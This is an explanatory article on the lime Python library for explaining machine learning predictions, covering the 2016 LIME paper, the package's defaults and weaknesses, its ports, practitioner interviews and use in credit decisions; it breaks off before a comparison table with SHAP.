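# The lime Python library: how it works, who uses it and how far its explanations can be trusted

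## What is lime, and what did the 2016 paper show?

lime is an open-source Python package that explains single predictions of a machine learning model. For one input, such as an e-mail or a photograph, it produces a short list of the parts of that input that pushed the model towards its answer or away from it, with a weight for each. The package takes its name from the method it implements: LIME, in capitals, stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations.

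Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), three researchers at the University of Washington, introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a paper for the data-mining conference KDD. The software came out alongside the paper, and its code repository dates from 15 March 2016, according to ecosyste.ms' *Lime*, an entry in an index of open-source projects. On 2 April Marco Tulio Ribeiro introduced the package in a blog post, *LIME*, and noted that it could not yet explain image classifiers. At that stage lime handled only text. An early README file for *lime* required the user to supply a function that takes raw text and returns a probability for each class. That June, in a shorter paper with the same title, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) outlined a live demonstration on newsgroup posts, film reviews and the politeness of sentences.

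### The newsgroup classifier

The paper's running example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on part of 20 newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts. It correctly classified 94% of the posts it was tested on, none of which it had seen in training, and most practitioners would have taken that as a reason to use it.

An explanation of one of the classifier's predictions gave the most weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the Atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so accuracy on them could not reveal the problem. Removing the headers did not fix this, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted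 often.

This flaw was known before LIME. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a page in the user guide of the machine learning library scikit-learn, had already warned that classifiers overfit to headers such as NNTP-Posting-Host. In the guide's example, a simple classifier's F-score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.88 to 0.78 when headers, signatures and quoted passages were removed from the test posts. The guide's method for finding the offending words was to print the highest-weighted features of a naive Bayes model, which keeps one readable weight per word. Many other models have no such list of weights. A random forest, for instance, averages the votes of hundreds of decision trees.

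LIME avoids this by treating every model as a black box, which it queries for predictions without looking inside. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), a workshop paper from the same summer, argues for separating the explanation from the model in this way. One benefit is that the same kind of explanation works for a neural network and a random forest, so a user can compare the two.

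### How LIME builds an explanation

Models often use features that people can't read, such as the embeddings in many text classifiers, which represent each word as a long row of numbers. LIME's explanations therefore use an interpretable representation, a set of on/off features that people can understand. For text, each feature is the presence of a word. For an image, each feature is a superpixel, a patch of adjacent, similar pixels that LIME either leaves unchanged or turns grey. In the paper's notation, $x$ is the input as the model receives it and $x'$ is its on/off version, a vector of zeros and ones.

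Switching some of these features off gives a perturbed sample, an altered copy of the input. In Ribeiro's post, "I hate this movie" becomes "I hate movie", "I this movie", "I movie" and so on. LIME runs the black-box model on each copy, then fits a surrogate model to the predictions. The surrogate is a small linear model with one weight per on/off feature, and those weights are the explanation. In this example, "hate" should get nearly all the weight, because removing it changes the prediction, while removing the other words hardly does.

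The surrogate only has to match the black-box model near the input being explained, and how closely it does so is called local fidelity. O'Reilly's *Introduction to local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME)* illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu. Three symptoms may describe the model's behaviour well for patients similar to the one whose prediction is being explained, but badly for patients in general.

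Ribeiro and colleagues write the search for an explanation as a minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \bigl[\, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) \,\bigr]$$

$f$ is the black-box model, and $f(x)$ is the probability it assigns to one class (with several classes, LIME explains each separately). $G$ is the family of candidate surrogates, and $g$ is one of them. The function $\pi_x$ measures how close a perturbed sample is to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate with the lowest sum of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega(g)$, which balances faithfulness to $f$ against simplicity.

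The general formula leaves open what $G$, $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega$ are. For the paper, $G$ is the set of linear models, $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, and the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(\frac{-D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over $N$ perturbed samples, where $z_i'$ is the on/off version of sample $i$ and $z_i$ is the same sample in the form the model accepts. The bracket is the difference between the model's prediction and the surrogate's. The exponential kernel $\pi_x(z)$ weights this difference, using a distance $D$ (cosine distance for text, straight-line distance for images) and a kernel width $\sigma$, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance from the input.

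With the four-word sentence above and a kernel width of 0.25, a copy with one word missing lies at a cosine distance of 0.13 and gets a weight of about 0.75. With two words missing the weight is 0.25, and with three it is 0.02. A wider kernel would give distant copies more weight, so the surrogate would describe a larger neighbourhood.

The complexity term $\Omega(g)$ is infinite if the surrogate has more than $K$ non-zero weights and zero otherwise, so the user never sees more than $K$ words or superpixels. Finding the best set of $K$ features would take too long, so the paper's Algorithm 1 approximates it. It first draws $N$ perturbed samples, choosing at random both how many features to keep and which ones. For each sample it records the on/off vector, the black-box model's prediction and the kernel weight. It then runs Lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, to choose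 $K$ features, and fits their final weights by least squares.

Each weight estimates how much the predicted probability would change if the word were removed. In an example from the early README, a classifier gives a post a 0.57 probability of being atheist, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. A user can check this by deleting the words and running the model again.

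The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the model's speed and on $N$, not on the size of the training data. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Google's Inception, an image-recognition network, took about ten minutes. Inception labelled one picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32 against 0.24 for the right answer. The explanation highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have.

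The paper describes two weaknesses. First, the interpretable representation cannot capture some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can express that, because the tone covers the whole picture. Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful, though LIME can measure the misfit on its own samples and report it to the user. The paper also calls the method fairly robust to the noise from random sampling. Later researchers disagreed, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on the method, lists unstable explanations among LIME's five recurring problems.

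### Choosing explanations that represent a whole model

One explanation helps a user decide whether to act on one prediction, but it is not enough to decide whether to deploy the model. Users do not have time to read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues added submodular pick, a procedure that selects a small number $B$ of inputs whose explanations together cover as much of the model's behaviour as possible. They call the combination of LIME and submodular pick SP-LIME.

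The procedure explains every input in a set and arranges the results in a table $\mathcal{W}$, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The entry $\mathcal{W}_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of input $i$. Each feature then gets a global importance score. For text, this is the square root of the feature's column total, $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i \mathcal{W}_{ij}}$, so a word that matters in many explanations scores high. The coverage of a selection is the summed importance of all features that appear in at least one of the chosen explanations. Each feature counts only once, so a second explanation built on the same words adds no coverage.

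Finding the selection with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known. Submodular pick adds one input at a time, always choosing the one that raises coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that an extra input adds less the more inputs the selection already holds. For such functions, this greedy approach reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The paper gives no importance score for images, because superpixels in different photographs don't correspond to each other.

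### The experiments

All the quantitative tests used text except the last, which used photographs. None used a table of customer or loan records, though many businesses run their models on such data. The tests ran on the team's research code, not on the lime package, which is a cleaned-up version of it. The *lime experiments* repository holds the research code as it stood when the team wrote the paper.

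The first test asked whether explanations name the features that a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews and trained sparse logistic regression models and decision trees on them, with at most ten features per prediction. A person can read both kinds of model directly, so the true features were known. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of them for both models on both sets of reviews. The other methods tested did worse. One of them, a greedy method that repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction flips, did badly on decision trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing. The result is good evidence that LIME is faithful to small models, but the models people need LIME for are much more complex than these.

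A second test simulated users who distrust certain words. The team marked a random quarter of all features as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed. The simulated user had to judge whether each prediction was trustworthy from its explanation alone. Across four kinds of model and both sets of reviews, LIME's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 91.8 to 96.7 out of 100. Parzen windows, an older method that approximates the whole model at once, scored between 81.7 and 94.3 and came within two points of LIME on random forests. The greedy method stayed below 60, partly because its explanations carry no weights, so the simulated user rejected any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. A random list of ten words will contain one about 94% of the time. The simulated user also did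 exact arithmetic with LIME's weights, which a person glancing at a bar chart does not do.

The third simulation tested whether explanations help users choose between models. The team added ten misleading features to the data and trained pairs of random forests that scored within 0.1% of each other on validation data but at least 5% apart on test data. Simulated users who saw LIME explanations picked the better forest more often than those who saw greedy explanations, and submodular pick helped most when users saw only a few examples.

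For the tests with people, the team used the newsgroup data again. They compared the original classifier with a "cleaned" one, trained after they removed many of the misleading words by hand. They collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects and ran both classifiers on them to find out which was better in practice.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
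|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier with the higher test accuracy was the wrong choice. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts compared explanations from both classifiers and chose which would do better in the real world. Each saw six documents with six words per explanation, and 100 people took part in each version of the test. Most chose correctly with either explanation method. They did better with LIME than with the greedy explanations, and much better when the documents were selected by submodular pick than at random. The task suited laypeople, who can see that "Host" is no evidence of atheism, but they might not be able to spot a bad feature in a credit model.

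Crowd workers could also improve the original classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words for deletion, and the team retrained a separate classifier for each person. Five new people then did the same for each of those ten classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting fifty, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know about those pages. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds leading to each final classifier took just under eleven minutes of work. With submodular pick, workers removed about 200 words over those three rounds, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those words.

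In the paper's best-known experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The team then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

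| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes its sample as small. No comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it. The flaw was also easy to see, because snow fills a large, connected part of a photograph, superpixels can show it, and people know it is not part of a wolf.

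## How does lime compute an explanation for text, tables and images?

The package has one explainer for text, one for tables and one for images, and each has a method called `explain_instance`. For a newsgroup post, the call looks like this:

```python
explainer = LimeTextExplainer(class_names=["atheism", "christian"])
exp = explainer.explain_instance(post, model.predict_proba, num_features=6)
```

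Here `post` is the raw text and `model.predict_proba` is the function that returns the model's probability for each class. `num_features` is the paper's $K$, the maximum number of words in the explanation. The explainer makes the perturbed samples, runs the model on them and measures how far each one is from the original. It then passes the on/off vectors, the model's probabilities and the distances to the core code in `lime_base.py`, which all three explainers share. The repository's last recorded change was on 25 July 2024, according to ecosyste.ms' *LIME*.

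### The shared core

The core first turns each distance $d$ into a weight, using the kernel width $\sigma$:

$$w(d) = \sqrt{\exp\!\left(\frac{-d^2}{\sigma^2}\right)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The package takes a square root that is not in the paper's formula, so the weight falls more slowly with distance and the same kernel width covers a larger neighbourhood. For example, "I hate this movie" with one word missing has a weight of 0.75 under the paper's formula and 0.87 in the package.

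Next the core selects features. The paper used Lasso, which is still an option in the package, but the default method depends on how many features the user asks for. For up to six, lime uses forward selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the surrogate's fit. Choosing six words from a post with 200 distinct words this way takes 1,185 regressions. For seven or more, lime fits one regression on all the features and keeps those with the largest absolute weights. A seven-word explanation can therefore differ from a six-word explanation of the same prediction by more than the extra word. The text and table explainers use ten features by default, so most users get the single-regression method.

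Once the features are chosen, the core fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The original LIME paper used plain least squares. The penalty constant, `alpha`, is 1, which is tiny compared with the thousands of samples. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a mathematical analysis of the table explainer, found virtually no difference between the two methods at the default settings.

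The core returns four things:

- the weights, sorted by absolute size
- the intercept, which is the surrogate's prediction when every selected feature is off
- the surrogate's own prediction for the original input
- $R^2$, which measures how well the surrogate reproduces the model's predictions on the weighted samples

In the default modes, every feature of the original input is on, so the surrogate's prediction for it is the intercept plus all the weights. If this sum is far from the model's probability, the surrogate is inaccurate even for the input it is meant to explain. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant. The package stores $R^2$ as `score`, but the standard notebook display shows only the class probabilities, a bar chart of the weights and the input. The core computes $R^2$ on the same samples it used to fit the surrogate, so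 the fit looks slightly better than it would on new samples.

The main defaults, from the code and lime's API reference, are these:

| | Text | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is on if | the word is present | the value is in the same range or category as the original | the superpixel is visible |
| Samples, including the original | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | cosine × 100 | straight-line | cosine |
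| Kernel width | 25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.25 |
| Features in the explanation | up to 10 | up to 10 | all superpixels |
| Classes explained | class 1 | class 1 | the five most probable |

The default, class 1, is the second class because Python counts from zero. This does no harm when there are two classes, since the weights for one are the weights for the other with the signs reversed. But if a model has twenty classes, a user who keeps the default gets an explanation of the second class even when the model has predicted the ninth.

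### Text

The text explainer splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation and makes each distinct word a feature. It treats "Host" and "host" as two features, even if capitalization doesn't affect the model's output. To create each sample, it deletes a random number of randomly chosen words, as in the paper. It always deletes at least one word and sometimes deletes all of them.

The distance is 100 times the cosine distance between the on/off vectors of the sample and the original. If $s$ of $n$ distinct words are missing, this comes to $100\,(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/n})$. The factor of 100 has no effect of its own, because a kernel width of 25 on this scale is the same as 0.25 on the ordinary one. For a text with 20 distinct words, the weights $\exp(-d^2/(2 \cdot 25^2))$ are:

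| Words removed | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 68.4 | 0.02 |

A sample's weight depends only on the share of words it lacks. In a post with 400 distinct words, a sample that lacks 40 of them also gets a weight of 0.98, although a reader might not call it a close copy. Still, the kernel concentrates the fit on samples with fewer missing words. In a long text, about half of the samples lack more than half of the words, but together they carry only about 18% of the total weight.

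By default, lime treats a text as a bag of words, so every occurrence of a word belongs to the same feature. When lime switches off "not", it deletes every "not" in the text. This suits a model that only counts words. If the model uses word order, however, one "not" may affect the prediction while another doesn't, and deleting words also brings together words that were apart. For such models the user can set `bow=False`, which makes each occurrence a separate feature. Lime then replaces words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them, so the other words keep their positions. The user can change the placeholder with `mask_string`, for instance to a symbol that the model already treats as a missing word. According to lime's *Releases* page, `mask_string` and an option to treat each character as a feature were added later.

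The current README has an updated version of the example with "Host" and "NNTP", in which "christian" is class 1. Words that favour Christianity therefore have positive weights and appear in orange, while words that favour atheism have negative weights and appear in blue. The README calculates the probability of atheism without the two header words as 0.58 − 0.14 − 0.11 = 0.31, but the correct total is 0.33. The early README also has 0.31, so someone probably updated the other numbers but not the total.

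The surrogate has no term for combinations, so adding weights in this way assumes that each word has the same effect whether or not the other is there. If either header word alone were enough to produce the prediction, deleting one would barely change the model's output and deleting both would change it a lot. The two weights would describe neither case well.

### Tables

An age or an income has no obvious equivalent to removing a word from a text, so lime's table explainer discretizes numbers, replacing each one with the range it falls in. By default, it cuts each numerical column at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data, which gives four ranges with about a quarter of the data in each. The feature for that column is then 1 if a sample's value is in the same range as the original value, and 0 otherwise.

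One of lime's own tests uses the Iris data, a set of measurements of flowers from three species. The cuts for petal length in this test are at 1.60, 4.35 and 5.10 cm. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4 cm, the feature is "petal length (cm) <= 1.60". It is on for every sample in the lowest quarter and off for all others, whether the petal measures 1.7 cm or 6 cm.

Suppose lime is explaining the prediction for one row of a table. It makes each sample in these steps:

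1. For every column separately, it picks one of the four ranges at random, in proportion to the training data.
2. It compares this range with the row's own and records a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't.
3. It draws an actual number from within the range, using a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the training data there, cut off at the edges.
4. It gives the complete row of numbers to the model.

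For a column of categories, such as occupation, lime draws categories in proportion to their frequency and records whether each one matches the category in the row being explained. The user has to declare such columns. Otherwise, lime treats the category codes as quantities and divides them into quartiles too.

Lime draws samples across the whole range of the training data, regardless of which row it is explaining. The row only determines which values count as a match. Lime also draws each column separately, so the samples don't preserve relations between columns, and one may combine the shortest petals with the widest ones.

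The API reference lists a setting, `sample_around_instance`, that centres the samples on the row. It works only with discretization off, when lime draws each number from a normal distribution centred by default on the training mean. Discretization is on by default, and lime doesn't warn users that the setting has no effect while it is on.

Only the kernel is left to make the explanation local, and at the default width it does little. With discretization on, lime measures distance on the on/off features, not on the original numbers. The squared distance is therefore the number of columns $m$ in which a sample falls outside the row's own range. With $p$ columns and a kernel width of $0.75\sqrt{p}$, the weight is

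$$w = \exp\!\left(\frac{-m}{2 \cdot 0.75^2\, p}\right) = \exp\!\left(-0.889\,\frac{m}{p}\right)$$

A sample that differs from the row in every column still has a weight of $\exp(-0.889)$, or 0.41, however many columns there are. A typical sample differs in three quarters of the columns and has a weight of 0.51. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as $\sqrt{0.75p}$, which would make the weights more equal still, but the code multiplies $\sqrt{p}$ by 0.75.)

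Without weighting, each column matches the row being explained in 25% of the samples. With ten columns, the default kernel has the same effect as raising this to about 27%, so the default neighbourhood is hardly smaller than the whole training range.

With a very wide kernel, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for a column's weight reduces to the model's average prediction over samples that match the row in that column, minus its average prediction over samples that don't. In both averages, the other columns vary over the training data.

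MindSpore's *Using Tabular Explainers*, a tutorial for a machine learning framework with its own version of lime, has an example from the Iris data. It explains a prediction of the species setosa:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| petal length (cm) <= 1.60 | 0.818 |
| sepal width (cm) > 3.30 | 0.082 |
| petal width (cm) <= 0.30 | 0.036 |
| sepal length (cm) <= 5.10 | −0.021 |

Petal length clearly matters most. Its weight means the predicted probability of setosa is about 0.82 higher, on average, for petals in the shortest quarter than for all longer ones. The table does not show how the prediction would change if this flower's petals were two millimetres longer, although many people would read it that way.

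Garreau and von Luxburg also point out that, because of discretization, the explanation depends only on the ranges that the row's values fall in. Two loan applicants whose values fall in the same quartiles get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model accepts one and rejects the other. A small change that moves a value across a boundary can produce a completely different explanation.

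Users can choose ten ranges per column instead of four, or use a small decision tree, fitted to the training labels, to divide each column into up to eight ranges that best separate the classes. Some columns end up with fewer ranges than the user asked for. For example, if more than three quarters of a column's values are zero and the rest are positive, all three quartile boundaries are zero, leaving only the ranges "zero or less" and "more than zero".

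### Images

The image explainer first divides the picture into superpixels. Its default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both position and colour. For each sample, lime then hides each superpixel independently with probability one half. The text explainer instead first chooses how many words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely.

As a result, nearly all samples lie at a similar distance from the original. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of the samples hide between 40 and 60 of them. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) points out that the weight depends only on the share hidden. At the default width of 0.25, the weight is 0.67 for 40 hidden superpixels and 0.34 for 60, so most samples' weights are within a factor of two of each other. The kernel has almost no close copies to weight more heavily, because a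 sample with fewer than 25 hidden superpixels comes up less than once in a million draws. By contrast, in a text with 100 distinct words, about a quarter of the samples have fewer than 25 words missing.

An image explanation therefore describes how the model responds to pictures that are about half covered. A model trained on complete photographs may behave differently on such pictures. Garreau and Mardaoui show that with a very wide kernel, a superpixel's weight is the model's average prediction when that superpixel is visible minus the average when it is hidden.

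The explanation also depends on what lime puts in place of a hidden superpixel. The 2016 paper used grey, but the package uses the superpixel's own average colour unless the user sets `hide_color`. Superpixels are fairly even in colour by design, so this sometimes changes very little, and a smooth patch of snow stays white. If a model relies on that whiteness, as the paper's wolf classifier may have done, hiding the patch hardly affects the prediction and the patch's weight stays near zero. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula implies the same for any superpixel that closely resembles its replacement, however important it is to the model.

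The image explainer keeps every superpixel in the surrogate and selects which ones to show only at display time. By default, the display marks the five superpixels with the largest positive weights. It marks all five the same way, however much their weights differ, and omits evidence against the class unless the user asks for it.

Because lime can only give a weight to a whole superpixel, its explanation can't separate a dog from the lawn behind it if one superpixel covers part of both. Splitting an object across several superpixels can also make the weight of each piece small. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape extends over $k$ superpixels, and hiding any one of them makes the output 0. When one of these superpixels is visible, the other $k-1$ are all visible with probability $1/2^{k-1}$.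 When it is hidden, the output is always 0. Each superpixel therefore gets a weight of about $1/2^{k-1}$, and lime's results on an image of a handwritten digit matched this prediction.

For the same model, a shape that fits in one superpixel thus gets a weight of 1, while the same shape cut into five gets 1/16 for each piece, or 5/16 in total. Weights as small as 1/16 are also harder to tell from sampling noise. Real networks often recognise an object from part of it, so lime's weights for them should shrink less than for this detector.

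Quickshift groups pixels only by colour and position, with no information about what the picture shows. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which worked with medical images, reports that quickshift's superpixels become misleading when a picture is noisy or when one object partly covers another. The paper's tool lets the user draw superpixels by hand. This helps if the user knows which regions matter, but a user who draws only the expected regions may miss an unexpected cue elsewhere.

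Changing the algorithm is less work, and lime accepts any segmentation function. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared quickshift with three alternatives on biological images, including photographs of tobacco plants. All three marked fewer irrelevant areas than quickshift. Compact watershed, which produces small superpixels of even size, did best. According to the paper, it would probably do worse where the important areas are large and uneven, and the set of tobacco images was too small. The comparison is a good reason to try more than one segmentation, but it doesn't show that any of them is a better default for every kind of picture.

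## Who took up lime, and what do companies use it for?

Ribeiro put the first version of lime on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, on 24 March 2016. The piwheels page *LIME* lists 17 releases that year and 11 in 2017. By September 2017 the package could explain predictions based on tables and images as well as text.

People other than Ribeiro made about half of the changes to lime's code. ecosyste.ms' *LIME* counts 427 commits, or recorded changes, from 60 e-mail addresses. Two of those addresses are Ribeiro's and account for 209 commits. Four other people made more than ten commits each.

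Lime probably appealed to users partly because it needs only a model's prediction function. A user can therefore explain a model built with a library newer than lime, or a model that a supplier keeps secret but lets customers query.

Releases slowed to three in 2018 and five in 2019. Version 0.2.0.0 dropped support for Python 2 in April 2020, and version 0.2.0.1, from 26 June 2020, is still the latest. The last recorded change to the repository came in July 2024, but people who install lime from PyPI get the 2020 code. In the year before ecosyste.ms' count, users opened eight issues and proposed four changes to the code, none of which were merged.

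People still download lime in large numbers. ecosyste.ms recorded 217,407 downloads from PyPI in one month of mid-2025, and 1,037 repositories that depend on lime. The *LIME* entry on DepScope, a service that rates packages, lists 112,705 downloads a week at the end of May 2026, or nearly 490,000 a month. The two services may count differently, so use may not have doubled. DepScope also gives lime 0 out of 25 for maintenance, but full marks for security.

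Download counts don't measure how many people use lime, either. Many software teams run servers that reinstall every package each time they test their code, and installing a package that depends on lime usually downloads lime as well.

### Ports, wrappers and rewrites

Two other developers soon brought LIME to R, a programming language popular with statisticians. Data Imaginist's *Announcing lime* presented their version on 14 September 2017, and it was available from CRAN, R's main package archive. They adapted the ideas to R instead of translating the Python code line by line, and at first they left out support for images. According to tidymodels' *LIME*, the R version now handles images too. It belongs to tidymodels, a collection of modelling packages backed by the company Posit.

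The R version prints $R^2$ next to every weight, which lime's notebook display does not. The announcement's example uses a model that classifies tumours as benign or malignant. $R^2$ for the first tumour was 0.57, which the post described as not a very good fit. A smaller kernel width moved the surrogate's prediction from 1.02 to 1.00, closer to the model's 0.996, and the post reported some improvement. But $R^2$ for that tumour fell to 0.48, so the surrogate now fit the tumour itself better and the samples around it worse.

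DIANNA, a Python library with several explanation methods, calls the lime package directly. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* imports lime's table explainer and passes the user's data to it, but with a default kernel width of 25, which is lime's default for text. For a table with ten columns, lime itself would use about 2.4. A sample that differs from the row being explained in all ten columns has a weight of 0.41 in lime and 0.99 through DIANNA, so DIANNA's kernel does almost nothing to make the explanation local.

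ELI5 and Skater, two Python packages for inspecting models, contain their own implementations of LIME, as do MindSpore and TrustyAI. The LIME explainer in TrustyAI, an open-source toolkit, draws 300 samples by default instead of the original package's 5,000, keeps only those close to the input and uses a fixed random seed. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports somewhat more stable weights from this version than from the original on a credit dataset.

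A company that says it uses LIME may be running the lime library, a wrapper around it with different settings, or a separate implementation of the method. Two of these tools can explain the same prediction differently even when neither has a bug.

### What practitioners told interviewers

In three interview studies, researchers asked practitioners how they use explanations. The studies cover LIME as a method and do not distinguish the package from its rewrites. The largest, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 described how their organisations used them.

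Of the eight deployments that the paper summarises, five served engineers who were checking their own models, and the other three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None served the customers affected by the decisions. One reason was that explanations often disagreed with the judgement of experts in the field, so organisations preferred to have someone check them first.

The most common explanations in the study used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, a rival Python package to LIME, applies this method to models. It gives each feature a share of the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction.

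One firm in the study explains credit models for financial institutions. It had compared the two methods and found that LIME gave explanations that did not match human intuition. This is weak evidence against LIME, because a counterintuitive explanation can be correct, as it was for the wolf classifier.

In the second study, *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. Many had tried methods such as LIME and SHAP to find out why a model made a particular decision, but they were often uneasy about them, mostly because the results were unstable and the methods were hard to understand. A principal data scientist in banking called LIME "highly volatile" because its results differed greatly from run to run. This person found SHAP consistent, but would not say it was good enough. The complaint about instability is harder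 to dismiss than one about a clash with intuition, because a change between runs is a fault whatever the right explanation is.

For the third study, *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Their descriptions of each participant's work link only one to LIME, a data engineer who works on insurance, while at least four use Shapley values. The abstract nevertheless says that practitioners frequently use SHAP and LIME. For eight of the 14, the paper lists no standard practice.

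All three teams found participants largely through their own contacts or member organisations, so their studies cannot show what share of companies use LIME. All three found that it is mainly a tool for technical staff, and SHAP came out ahead where they compared the two.

### Explaining refused loans

Lending is a good test of whether LIME can serve customers too, because the law often requires lenders to explain their decisions. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", a duty that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official interpretation of the rules requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but does not prescribe a method for finding them. In Europe, the General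 Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

A lender that uses logistic regression can work out the reasons for a prediction from the model's weights. *Explanations of Machine Learning predictions* (Visani, Chesani and colleagues, 2020) proposed using LIME for models without readable weights. The team, from the University of Bologna and the Italian credit bureau CRIF, used 56,311 loan applications pooled from several Italian institutions. Their boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, predicted defaults better than logistic regression, and they used LIME to explain its predictions.

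They show three runs of LIME each for one good payer and one bad payer. The three explanations for each person were nearly the same, and the main factors, the applicant's credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments, were plausible. For the bad payer, however, the surrogate predicted a default probability above 1, which is impossible. A linear surrogate's output has no upper limit, so this can happen whenever the model's own probability is high.

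Visani and colleagues also warn that LIME becomes unreliable with many variables or correlated ones. Credit data often has both. In a follow-up paper, *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), Visani, Bagli and colleagues called a stability check crucial and proposed two ways to do it. Their work was a trial on past applications, not a system that sent reasons to applicants.

A notebook from the software company H2O.ai demonstrates the same idea. Hall (2017) trained a boosted-tree model on public data about 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan and used LIME to derive reason codes for the riskiest customer in the test data. Reason codes are the short standard reasons that lenders give. Hall mentions the lime package but writes out a simple version of the method for teaching.

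The notebook is meant to explain the prediction for customer 29116, a 59-year-old with a credit limit of 20,000 Taiwan dollars. But its code mistakenly measures the samples' distances from customer 22760, who is about 40 and has a far higher limit. The surrogate therefore gives the most weight to samples that resemble the wrong person. The code runs without an error, and a reader who saw only the resulting reasons could not detect the mistake.

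H2O's commercial software, Driverless AI, has also generated reason codes with K-LIME, the company's own variant of LIME. This use is closer to real lending decisions, but it doesn't involve the lime package. According to Hall's notebook, H2O's open-source library has supported Shapley values since version 3.24, and users can choose them instead of LIME.

### How LIME compared with SHAP on refused applicants

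The most thorough test of LIME in lending comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre in the United States. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) and the FinRegLab team tested tools from seven companies alongside open-source versions of LIME and SHAP. They trained their own models on American credit bureau records, using 44 features for the simple models and all 652 for the complex ones.

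For each of 3,000 applicants whom a model would refuse, each tool had to identify the four features that contributed most to the refusal. Of the five companies that took part in this task, four used SHAP and one used LIME. The researchers added two open-source versions of each method.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests. The first looked for other applicants with similar values on the four features. If those features really explain the refusal, the model should refuse the similar applicants too. The second test changed the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. The averages for the complex models were:

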